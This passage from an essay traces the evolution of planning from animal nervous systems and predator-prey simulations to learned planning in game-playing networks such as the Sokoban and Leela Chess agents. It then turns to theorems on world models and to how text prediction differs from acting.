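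In 1996 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with a complex environment. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, reply that an animal first needs a body that can sense and act as a unit. On their account, the earliest nervous systems coordinated the body's own contractions. A balloon-shaped animal that moves by squirting water has to contract much of its body at once while controlling the opening, which takes fast signals across sheets of connected cells. If they are right, having a body did drive the evolution of nervous systems, but through the need to coordinate the body itself rather than to deal with the environment.

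Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, proposes a sequence of steps from such beginnings to monkeys and apes. Early relatives of the vertebrates had three feedback loops: they stayed where food was plentiful, moved on when their intake fell, and fled from threats. Early vertebrates had two eyes, wired so that the animal turned away from a threat, and later gained a circuit that turned them towards prey. Around 500 million years ago, jawed fish developed a cerebellum that could learn to predict the sensations their own movements would cause. On land, animals could steer by distant landmarks. Early mammals were active at night and relied on smell and touch, and an expanding neocortex gave them a wider range of actions. Primates then began to predict which actions a movement would make possible, for example, that walking forward would bring a fruit within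 reach.

Only that last step resembles planning, and Cisek ties it to growth of the prefrontal cortex within the last 70 million years or so. That growth can't explain all planning, because rats pass the devaluation test and their ancestors separated from those of primates before then. Planning is therefore either older than primates or evolved more than once. Cisek expects some details of the sequence to be wrong, and the sequence follows only the human line, so it leaves out birds.

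Most animals that move seem to manage without planning. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) points out that innate responses to cues can time even long migrations almost optimally, that learned associations may work as well as planning in other situations, and that a brain able to plan uses more energy. So movement alone can't explain planning, and the explanation must include something that some moving animals face and others don't.

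### Seeing beyond the next move

MacIver proposes that distance vision made planning worthwhile. He compares the space in which an animal can detect an object with the space its body could enter before it managed to stop. He illustrates the second with a driver who meets a moose in fog. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers 14 metres a second. The driver needs about 0.2 seconds to react and perhaps another 0.5 to brake or swerve, during which the car travels about 10 metres. A driver who first sees the moose at 3 metres therefore cannot act in time to avoid it.

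Some animals can only ever sense a short distance ahead. The black ghost knifefish hunts at night in muddy Amazonian rivers by producing a weak electric field and sensing how prey distort it. MacIver and his colleagues measured the region in which it could detect a water flea and the region its body could reach in a given time. The two matched best for movements lasting 432 milliseconds. The fish needs about 100 milliseconds to react and 200 to stop, a total MacIver considers close to that figure. Doubling the range of such a sense takes at least sixteen times the power, because the signal spreads out on the way to the prey and again on the way back. Selection therefore works against any range the fish can't use.

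Eyes collect light that the animal doesn't have to produce, so extending their range takes much less energy. A person with good eyesight can make out a rabbit a kilometre away, more than ten minutes' walk. An animal that sees prey this early may have several routes to it. One might be blocked, and another might expose the animal too soon. If the routes differ in their chances of success, selection should favour animals that can compare them before setting off. MacIver calls this the Buena Vista Sensing Club hypothesis, after the Spanish for "good view".

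His hypothesis allows that planning can be useful to short-sighted animals. An animal with a memorised map could plan a trip to a flowering plant that it can't see. But a map can't show a predator's present position, so the hypothesis mainly concerns planning around things that move.

MacIver acknowledged in 2009 that there was too little data on animal planning to test the idea. He also noted that humans might be an exception. A part of the prefrontal cortex that seems important for planning is nearly twice as large in humans as in the closest other primate, yet human eyesight is not significantly sharper. He suggested that language lets people make plans involving places that only others have seen.

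In 2017 MacIver, Lars Schmitz and colleagues measured the eye sockets of fossils and found that eyes nearly tripled in size just before vertebrates began to live on land. They calculated that bigger eyes would have helped an animal a great deal when looking through air, but hardly at all when looking through water. In *A short natural history of mental time travels*, Osvath and Johansson (2024) summarise the proposal that fish looking out above the surface could see at least a hundred times further, and may have followed the sight of insects onto land. The fossils are good evidence that seeing far was useful, but they can't show whether the animals compared routes or simply crawled towards the nearest insect.

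### Prey, predator and refuge

Mugan and MacIver used simulations to test the link to planning. Their prey starts in a fixed cell on a 15-by-15 grid and has to reach a refuge at least fourteen moves away. The predator starts in a random cell and moves about one and a half times as fast. It chases the prey on three moves out of four and otherwise moves at random, but it always attacks prey within reach.

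A planning prey imagines a branching tree of its own moves and the predator's likely replies, and estimates from many imagined continuations how good each first move would be. It makes one move, looks at what the predator has done, and plans again. When the predator is out of sight, the prey assumes a possible location for it at the start of each imagined sequence. The experimenters let the prey imagine 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states per move. With four directions, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, so even with 5,000 states the prey can look only about six moves ahead, less than half the distance to the refuge.

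A habit prey has a library of routes on which the best planners had survived. If it can see the predator at the start, it considers only routes that worked against a predator in that position. It picks a route, favouring those that have worked well for it before, and follows that route to the end whatever the predator does.

The first experiment used an empty grid to represent open water. The prey saw between one and five cells ahead, while the predator saw everything. Survival rose with the prey's visual range, and imagining more states helped more when the prey could see further. But the survivors mostly took similar routes along the edges of the grid, and prey that copied those routes by habit survived about as often as the best planners at every visual range.

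In the second experiment the prey could see across the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by entropy, which Conant and Ashby had used for the spread of outcomes. Here it is 0 on an empty grid and would be 1 if half the cells were blocked. They generated 20 grids at each of ten levels:

| Entropy | Blocked cells, out of 225 | Routes that survivors took | Survival |
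|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.3 | Up to about 12 | Much the same each time | No significant difference |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | About 18 to 33 | Varied | Planning clearly better than habit |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | About 43 to 71 | Much the same each time | No significant difference |

Planning was therefore worthwhile when about one cell in nine was blocked, which is fairly open ground. On such grids, poorly connected corners lie next to open areas that connect to many other places. The prey could hide behind an obstacle, move back and forth to stay out of sight, or draw the predator to one side and leave by the other. Which of these worked depended on what the predator had just done, so the prey could not rely on a stored route. Prey also had to see far ahead for planning to help. On the most varied grids, planners limited to seeing five cells ahead survived no more often than habit prey with a full view.

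Mugan and MacIver related the grids to real habitats by measuring how unevenly gaps are distributed in a landscape seen from above. They used this measure to sort the grids into land, coastal water with at most small patches of seagrass, and structured water such as reefs and salt marshes. Planning's advantage over habit was highly statistically significant on land but not significant in either kind of water. The land grids where planning did better resembled savanna, and aerial images of the Okavango Delta in Botswana fall in the same range on the measure.

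This comparison is weaker than the one between levels of clutter. The ranges for the three habitats overlap, so at least 51 of the 200 grids counted towards two of them. The coastal result was also fairly close to significance (*p* = 0.07). The prey in both aquatic classes could see across the whole grid, so the result depends only on the arrangement of obstacles and doesn't account for the murkiness of water.

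### What the simulation assumed

The simulated predator did not plan. The prey knew the whole map in advance and had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Real prey have to learn both, and they can be killed while learning about predators. Imperfect knowledge would make planning less useful, but the study didn't measure by how much.

The simulation also left out the cost of planning, called *c* in the example of the junction. Mugan and MacIver compared survival alone, although they note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. They also tested a hybrid prey that followed habit in poorly connected places and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of a prey that planned all the time. An animal could therefore get most of the benefit of planning with less computation,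 if it could tell where to plan.

The design of the habit prey matters most. Once it has chosen a route, it ignores even a predator directly in front of it, which no real animal would do. A planning prey looks at the predator after every move, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of feedback. It needed a third kind of prey, with a cached policy that stores an action for each combination of prey and predator positions (about 50,000 on an empty grid). This prey would react to every move of the predator without imagining any of them in advance. Mugan and MacIver didn't train habits by trial and error because the two kinds of prey would then have started with different knowledge.

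A cached policy of this kind might do quite well on a familiar grid, but it would have to learn most of its 50,000 entries by being chased, and start again whenever the obstacles changed. The planner needs only the new map. So the best argument for planning here depends on both the danger of learning by trial and error and changes in the surroundings. The simulation didn't test this argument directly, because every habit prey started with routes that had already worked.

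### Mice and a robot

The same group later built an arena with movable obstacles, in which a robot chases live mice and gives them unpleasant puffs of air. Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) report in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* that mice took more varied paths and paused more often when the robot and obstacles were present. During pauses they peeked round obstacles, and they lured the robot into positions that made escape easier. The simulated planners behaved very similarly. But peeking also gives a mouse more feedback, and a mouse could learn that luring works without imagining the robot's next move.

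In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) built a program that plans while the robot chases it. They scored both the program and the mice by the share of runs completed without a puff. The program matched the mice, so planning is enough for the task, but the mice may do it another way.

*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. It compares mice with TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning program that plans with a learned world model, run in a simulated version of the task. The places the mice and the program visited overlapped by only 20.9%. About 70% of the mouse trajectories followed walls, while the program took direct paths. Mice avoided the predator after one encounter and kept avoiding it, but the program typically needed several puffs before it changed its behaviour. The paper attributes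 this to caution that evolution has built into mice. Such selection is evidence that danger shapes behaviour, but caution can take the place of planning.

Mice can also use simple rules to choose an escape route. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored an arena for about ten minutes and then heard or saw something threatening. The straight path to shelter led to a dead end, and on 82% of 61 trials the mice took one of the two open side paths, leaving the threat platform in about two and a half seconds. The length of each path and its angle to the shelter determined their choices. To weigh these two quantities, a mouse must learn something about the layout, but it needn't work through what would happen along each path.

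Mice can plan routes when nothing is chasing them. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) gave mice a new start and a new visually marked goal on every trial in complicated mazes, so no fixed route would work. The strongest evidence for planning in these mouse studies comes from this experiment with changing goals.

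### Warm blood, fruit, company and tools

A long view on land may not have been enough to produce planning, since Osvath and Johansson doubt that planning appeared soon after vertebrates left the water. Amphibians still have the Mauthner neurons that trigger a fish's fastest escape, and their hippocampus differs little from that of their ancestors. They also have to stay near moisture, and Osvath and Johansson argue that an animal that can't travel far gains little from imagining long journeys. Lizards have a more elaborate hippocampus and learn about space in more ways, but they are constrained too, because they depend on the sun for warmth.

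On their account, the decisive change was becoming warm-blooded. Birds and mammals use about twenty times as much energy as reptiles of the same size, eat roughly ten times as much food by weight, and have at least twenty times as many neurons. They can also search for food over great distances, at night and in bad weather. In the junction example, a warm-blooded animal visits more trees and loses more from each empty one. Planning may also take less energy, because neurons work more efficiently at higher temperatures. But researchers have run few tests of planning on amphibians and reptiles, so some of the apparent difference may reflect a lack of evidence.

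Mugan and MacIver accept part of this. They think planning probably began in early mammals that used smell to find their way among dens and insect nests, which stay put. Such an animal would plan a route once and then repeat it out of habit. Distant vision would have favoured replanning from moment to moment only later, on patchy ground. On this view, the visual-range hypothesis explains one demanding kind of planning, while planning itself began with foraging.

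Fruit eating is the usual proposed explanation for planning in primates. Trees ripen at different times and empty quickly, so a fruit eater must choose where to go many times a day as the amounts of food change, while a leaf eater finds a meal almost anywhere. Cisek adds that moving between branches is risky, which favours judging a tree from a distance before setting off. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. This went against Robin Dunbar's proposal that keeping track of companions drove the growth of primate brains. Companions do resemble predators in that they move for their own reasons and react to what an animal does. But brain size measures planning very indirectly, so neither result settles why planning evolved.

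Tool use provides better direct evidence of planning, but it seems less likely to be its cause. Van Schaik and colleagues cite experiments in which bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, took it away and kept it for use up to 14 hours later. Western scrub-jays stored food in a room where they had learned they would wake up without any. The jays planned without tools, and few animals use tools at all. Mugan and MacIver suggest that circuits for planning routes evolved first and were later used for toolmaking and social decisions.

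### Spiders, octopuses, reef fish and orangutans

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, hunts other spiders and has very sharp eyesight for an animal its size. In experiments published in 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed spiders on a platform from which they could see prey and two raised routes, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders had to climb down before choosing a route, losing sight of the prey, and still tended to choose correctly. This fits the visual-range hypothesis and contradicts the idea that planning needs warm blood or a large brain. The spiders may rely on something simpler, though, such as following a line with their eyes until they meet a gap, in which case they would search largely by moving their eyes.

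Octopuses live in water, where animals can't see far, yet they solve problems flexibly, and some carry coconut shells to hide under later. MacIver counted them among the long-sighted animals in 2009. His hypothesis depends on sensing range relative to stopping distance, so an animal that crawls slowly may qualify without seeing very far. Octopuses are mostly solitary and short-lived, so social life is unlikely to explain their abilities.

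Reef fish are harder to explain, because the simulation found no significant advantage for planning on reef-like grids. Mugan and MacIver mention triggerfish and groupers, which hunt with moray eels, as rare exceptions. A grouper that has lost its prey in a crevice may shake its head at an eel, which can follow the prey inside. The grouper seems to choose this action for its result, but it might have learned that head-shaking near an eel leads to food. Many bony fish can also reach a goal from new starting points and may take shortcuts, so they have maps. Mugan and MacIver suggest that fish use these maps for something other than planning.

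The orangutans' case depends on memory. Male orangutans with cheek pads give loud calls that carry more than a kilometre through dense Sumatran forest, and they face one way during each call. Van Schaik and colleagues analysed 1,169 calls from 15 males and measured the angle between the direction of each call and the male's later direction of travel. If the two were unrelated, the average angle would be 90 degrees. After the day's first spontaneous call, the median was 45 degrees one hour later and 62 degrees six hours later.

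Calls made just before the males settled for the night also predicted the direction they traveled the next day. The median angle between the call and travel directions was 49.5 degrees at eight in the morning and 50 at four in the afternoon, though only 24 cases remained by then. Travel directions changed from day to day, and the males took winding routes through the branches, so continuing to face the same way can't explain the match. A single dominant male made 696 of the calls.

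These males evidently settle on a direction long before they travel in it. The calls don't show whether a male compared several destinations, which would be planning, or had just one in mind. But if the males do plan, they rely little on seeing far. Van Schaik and colleagues predict planning where targets move often and unpredictably, travel takes a lot of energy, and the animal can already meet the energy needs of a large brain, and none of these conditions requires seeing far.

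### An objection to the whole comparison

All these comparisons treat planning as one ability that a spider, an octopus and an ape might share. Barton and Barrett objected to that assumption in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025). They argue that comparative psychologists take abilities familiar from humans, look for them in other species, and treat differences in bodies and senses as a nuisance to control for. Barton and Barrett think that the ways an animal senses and moves are part of its cognition, so controlling for them may leave nothing to compare. For example, most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm goes on exploring.

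They also point to the hidden-toy test. A baby that reaches for the wrong place may succeed if the experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up. If the test measured only a stored idea of where the toy is, these changes shouldn't matter. In another study, three primate species watched an experimenter's sleight of hand, and how well they predicted the outcome varied with how far their own thumbs could oppose their fingers. The same objection applies to brain size. Barton and Barrett compare relying on it to judging an engine's design by its volume.

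Barton and Barrett's argument is a strong reason to distrust rankings of species, since an octopus that fails a test designed for apes may have failed because of its arms. The argument is weaker against experiments within one species, such as the devaluation test, which compares rats with other rats that have the same paws and whiskers. Barton and Barrett would reply that such results never rule out every simpler mechanism. That is true, but the results do rule out some.

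MacIver's hypothesis withstands the objection better than most rival hypotheses. It comes from neuroethology, the study of nervous systems in natural behaviour, and Barton and Barrett want comparative psychologists to learn from that field. Under this hypothesis, the advantage of planning depends on what an animal can sense and how quickly it can stop, so the same habitat can favour planning in one species and habit in another.

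## Since 2017: software agents that learn to plan without a body

All animals have bodies, so comparing species can't show whether a system could learn to plan without one. Researchers can test this with programs that play board games or solve puzzles. Some of these programs plan because engineers wrote a search procedure into them. Others had none built in, and researchers had to examine their internal computations to find out whether they had learned one.

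### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

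*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term sends the search towards moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search ends up preferring and who eventually wins, so a better network improves the search and the search in turn improves the network.

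AlphaZero plans in the full sense without a body. But DeepMind's engineers wrote its search algorithm and gave it the rules as an exact world model, so it isn't evidence that training alone can produce planning.

MuZero, from 2019, had to learn its world model, though its search was still hand-written. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. Training only requires the world model to predict rewards, good moves and the final result, so MuZero would probably need more training before its search could be used for an unrelated goal, such as moving the king to a particular square.

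### A network that learned Sokoban from reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for the results of its own actions. It earned points for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, and lost a little for every step. Nobody gave it the rules or a search procedure. The network, of a design called DRC, has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out as a grid, with each part corresponding to a part of the board.

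This kind of training is model-free, like the learning behind animal habits. But the term describes only how the network learns, not what it computes once trained.

After a billion steps, the network solved 99% of Sokoban levels it had never seen. A rival design with a built-in module for simulating future moves solved 84% in the same set-up. Guez and colleagues capped each attempt at 120 steps, so the network made at least eight million attempts. Mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone within a level, but the network could make millions of them and start again each time.

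Guez and colleagues then tested whether extra time helped the network. They forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept processing the same picture. With the delay, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Waiting would not help a cached policy that only looked up an action for each board, and it did not help a plainer recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory.

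On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes without explicit search. A conventional tree search guided by a small network of the same family solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Reading the plan

An agent using complicated rules of thumb might also improve with extra time, so later researchers looked for the plan itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict specific facts from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe had to predict whether a box would later be pushed off it, and in which direction. Another had to predict whether the agent would step onto it, and from which side.

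The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square predicted its future almost as well as the numbers for the three-by-three block centred on it. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked.

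Giving the network five extra steps of thinking time made the decoded plans more accurate. During training, plans could first be decoded at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra steps, which suggests that the benefit comes from improving the plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that on hard levels a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The agent also often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step cost it 0.1 points. They suspected that circling gave it more time to plan. Forcing it to stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The plan was also worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments.

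The rewards make this behaviour reasonable. Finishing a level earns the agent 10 points, and six steps of thinking lose it 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six steps at the start raise the success rate by 4.7%, which is worth roughly half a point. Thinking that long at the start of every level would therefore gain about as much as it loses, while thinking only when the plan is poor should increase the total reward. The animal at the junction also had to weigh the disadvantages of planning against the loss from a bad choice, but the agent learned this balance in training without any hunger or danger.

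### How the plan is built

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Of the 96 grids of numbers in the network's three layers, 59 store parts of a route. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing what the 59 grids had carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the route grids cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to there being more route grids.

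The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks squares next to boxes, targets and the agent as the possible beginnings of routes.
2. It copies each mark to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner, so routes run straight until something stops them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along the route and erase its last few squares, which lets another route grow instead.
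4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The connections in the second step contain part of a world model, since they record that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they had trained separately. The agent had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but it solved a level 40 squares wide when they made these connections 1.4 times as strong.

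Whether this is search depends on the definition. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because a probe for the value of each plan found nothing. The mechanism described a year later does extend several routes, drop those that hit obstacles and let the rest compete. But the most strongly activated route wins, much as in Cisek's account of competing movements, and nobody has found a separate estimate of how good each route is. Still, the network works out where its pushes would lead before it makes them, which a cached policy never does, so it is fair to call this planning, though of a less deliberate kind than AlphaZero's.

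### Changing the plan and changing the goal

If the decoded plan guides the agent, editing it should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the network's internal activity so that it represented the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps of the plan on hard standard levels, and also tried to change which target would receive the next box.

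| Edit | Source | How often the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the longer path | Bush and colleagues | 90–99%, depending on the layer |
| Box takes the longer route | Bush and colleagues | 56–81% |
| Box moves in a different direction | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 49% on average, 82.5% if any of the other directions counts |
| Next box goes to a different target | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 4.6% on average, 13.2% at best |

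The two papers measured success differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Edits of the same size in random directions got the agent onto the longer path only about 30% of the time. Targeted edits sometimes failed. The agent tended to ignore an edit that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end, and when the researchers stopped imposing a poor route, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

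The last row bears on whether the network has general-purpose search. The low figure may mean that the probe found something that correlates with the choice of target but doesn't cause it, or that the network has no separate record of its current goal to edit. The second explanation fits the mechanism better, because the network builds routes backwards from wherever the targets appear on the board. If so, redirecting the agent would require moving the targets.

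The search can be pointed at new goals in that narrow sense, since the network handles arrangements of targets it has never seen, much as Matarić's robot Toto could use one map to reach different landmarks. But the network's goal is always to get boxes onto targets. To follow an instruction to clear the boxes off the targets, or to walk to the top left corner, it would need a way to receive that instruction and a way to start routes from somewhere else, and its training gave it neither.

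In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues came closer to editing a goal, using a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven of its internal grids that tracked the cheese's location. By altering these grids, they could partly control where the agent went, including sending it towards squares with no cheese. They didn't show that the network plans, though, and an agent can head for a marked spot with very little planning.

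### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess can help check whether learned look-ahead is specific to Sokoban. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, which excluded puzzles with the most obvious answers.

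Researchers altered the activity of a chess-playing neural network on one square at a time and measured how much its choice of move changed. Altering the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. Parts of the network carried information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In 2025 Diogo Cruz reported signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead in some positions and evaluates alternative lines of play.

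This is good evidence that the network uses a likely future position to choose its present move. It is weaker evidence that the network learned to plan on its own because, unlike the Sokoban agents, it was trained to predict the choices of a search program that looks ahead.

### The theorem on general agents

The Sokoban and chess studies each concern one game. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent competent at enough goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design, provided it meets the theorem's conditions. They model the agent as a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses actions based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. Its success must satisfy a regret bound, meaning that its chance of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, which can be quite large.

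The agent's choices reveal its world model. Suppose that shaking a certain branch brings down fruit 3 times in 10. A questioner who doesn't know this asks the agent to either whistle or stamp, then return to the branch and shake it ten times. If the agent whistles, it succeeds if fruit falls at most *r* times. If it stamps, it succeeds if fruit falls more than *r* times. Its first action therefore shows which result it was more likely to achieve.

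| *r* | Chance of "at most *r*" | Chance of "more than *r*" | First action of a flawless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Stamp |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Stamp |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Whistle |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Whistle |

The agent switches at *r* = 3, so the questioner estimates that fruit falls about 3 times in 10. If δ is 0.5, the agent may sometimes take the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. This is possible at *r* = 2 and *r* = 3 but not at 1 or 4, so the switch can come anywhere from 2 to 4 and the estimate is less precise.

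The bound on the error shrinks as goals get longer, in proportion to 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sub-goals. For an event with a 50% chance and a flawless agent, the bound is 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one has a bound twice as large, and needs about four times as many sub-goals to bring it back down. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if its limited success extends to very long goals.

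Richens and colleagues tested this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

The bound is loose for rare events. For an event that happens one time in a hundred, the bound with 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not distinguish such an event from one that never happens. This could be true of a rare fatal accident.

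The theorem also doesn't cover worlds in which the agent can die. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which lets it return to the branch as often as necessary. This assumption fails when an animal dies or a Sokoban box is pushed into a corner, because neither can be undone. Richens and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the risk of death might explain why animals have world models, because an animal that can't risk repeated attempts has to be competent the first time. This is plausible, but the theorem as proved doesn't establish it.

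The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to cope with enough changes to the environment itself must have learned which things cause which, a more demanding requirement. An animal that knows that two trees always fruit together can plan for either without knowing whether one affects the other. If someone cut one down, the animal would need that knowledge to predict whether the other would still fruit.

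### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random. The proof requires these agents to do more than half as well as the best possible agent (δ below 0.5). An agent that tossed a coin between whistling and stamping would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. For a coin-flip event, 51 sub-goals and a flawless agent, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

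The 2026 paper also needs far fewer goals when the agent doesn't randomise. Each question compares one run of successes with one run of failures. If an agent prefers "no fruit in three shakes" to "fruit in one shake", but prefers "fruit in one shake" to "no fruit in four", those two answers show that the chance of fruit per shake is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The extension to agents that can't see the whole environment is less informative than it sounds, because it holds even for an agent that can't tell any two places apart. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, with no penalty for taking a long time, so an agent can achieve them by wandering at random after its first choice, perhaps without noticing that it has succeeded. It only needs to know the odds well enough to make that first choice correctly. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an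 agent that saw nothing useful could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. The paper leaves open what an agent would have to know in the cases between these extremes, which include every animal.

Like the original theorem, the extension doesn't require an agent to have a body and doesn't show that it plans. Zhu remarks that any policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, and the theorem proves a precise version of this for competent agents, even those that only look up their answers. To find out whether a system plans, researchers have to look inside it, as with the Sokoban network, or observe what it does with extra time.

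### Which training tasks call for search

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the training environment helps to decide whether a network learns to search. Suppose training can make only a limited amount of improvement, *N*. It can spend an amount *x* on a search procedure that works everywhere, and divide the rest among special rules for *P* kinds of situation. Performance in each situation is then

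(*N* − *x*)/*P* + *f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is what the search procedure contributes. To take invented numbers, let *N* be 100 and *f*(*x*) be 5√*x*. With one kind of situation, the best choice is to spend about 6 units on search and the rest on rules. With two kinds it is 25 units, and with four or more it is all 100. A very varied environment makes special rules a poor investment.

In an essay on environments as a bottleneck (2020), Richard Ngo asked two separate questions about a training environment: how much better a generally intelligent system would do in it than a narrow one, and how easily training can reach the general system through small improvements. An environment might richly reward general intelligence and still never produce it, because it does not reward the intermediate steps. Ngo thought that finding environments that do well on both counts might be one of the main obstacles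 to building general AI.

The Sokoban results fit both arguments fairly well. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, a small version of the network did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, which suggests that it had largely learned rules specific to those levels. The full-sized network did only 6.5 points worse. Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those same levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large collection contains enough easy levels to prepare the network for harder ones, which is a small-scale version of Ngo's second question.

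But the network's design also mattered. The plainer recurrent network trained on the same game and gained nothing from thinking time. The DRC network's grid-shaped memory matches the board, and it applies the same connections at every square, so when it learns that a push moves a box one square, it learns this for the whole board. This makes a procedure for extending routes easy to learn. Design doesn't explain everything, though, since Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more standard image-processing network.

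The comparison of sizes also complicates Vendrov's argument that a small genome favours search over a long list of rules. In Sokoban, the larger network generalised better, but it also did about three times as much computation per move, so the benefit may have come from the extra computation available to work out a route.

Leela Chess Zero's network sits inside a search program and still learned to look ahead, presumably because that is a good way to predict what the search will choose. So giving a system a ready-made search procedure doesn't seem to remove the pressure on it to learn its own, though Hubinger and colleagues suggested it could reduce that pressure.

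Sokoban lacks varied goals. The network was trained only to put boxes on targets, so a planner with that goal built into its connections would have scored as well as one whose goal could be replaced. Hubinger and colleagues' argument implies that general-purpose search should become worthwhile only when goals vary so much that representing the goal separately is more efficient than building in each one. The theorem requires varied goals for a similar reason, since its proof derives the world model from how the agent's choices change with the goal.

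In 2021, DeepMind trained agents with simple simulated bodies on about 700,000 games with different rules and objectives, in a simulated world called XLand. The trained agents could often make progress in games they had not seen in training, including versions of hide-and-seek, and when they didn't know what to do, they tried things until something worked. One would expect varied goals to produce this flexibility, but an agent can use feedback in this way without predicting the result of any of its options.

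## Since 2020: what predicting text requires

The Sokoban network learned from the results of its own moves, whereas language models first learn from existing text. Engineers divide a huge quantity of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the network until it gives high probability to each token based on the ones before it. The network takes no actions during this stage, which makes the stage a good place to look for planning that didn't come from acting.

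Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text contains the words "she left the keys on the table". If the network gives "table" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The network then receives "table" as input and predicts the next token. Using the true text as input, whatever the network predicted, is called teacher forcing.

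The kitten in Held and Hein's gondola was in a similar position, since it saw where the walking kitten went but could not influence the route. Unlike the kitten, a text predictor has to guess what comes next at every step, and its wrong guesses change only its later guesses.

| Ingredient | Animal at the junction | Network learning to predict text |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Legs, eyes and a need for food | None |
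| Feedback | Its turn determines what it sees next | It reads the true next token whatever it predicted |
| Delay | Food appears only at the end of the path | Its predictions have no later effects |
| Real cost | Hunger, injury or death | A little probability |
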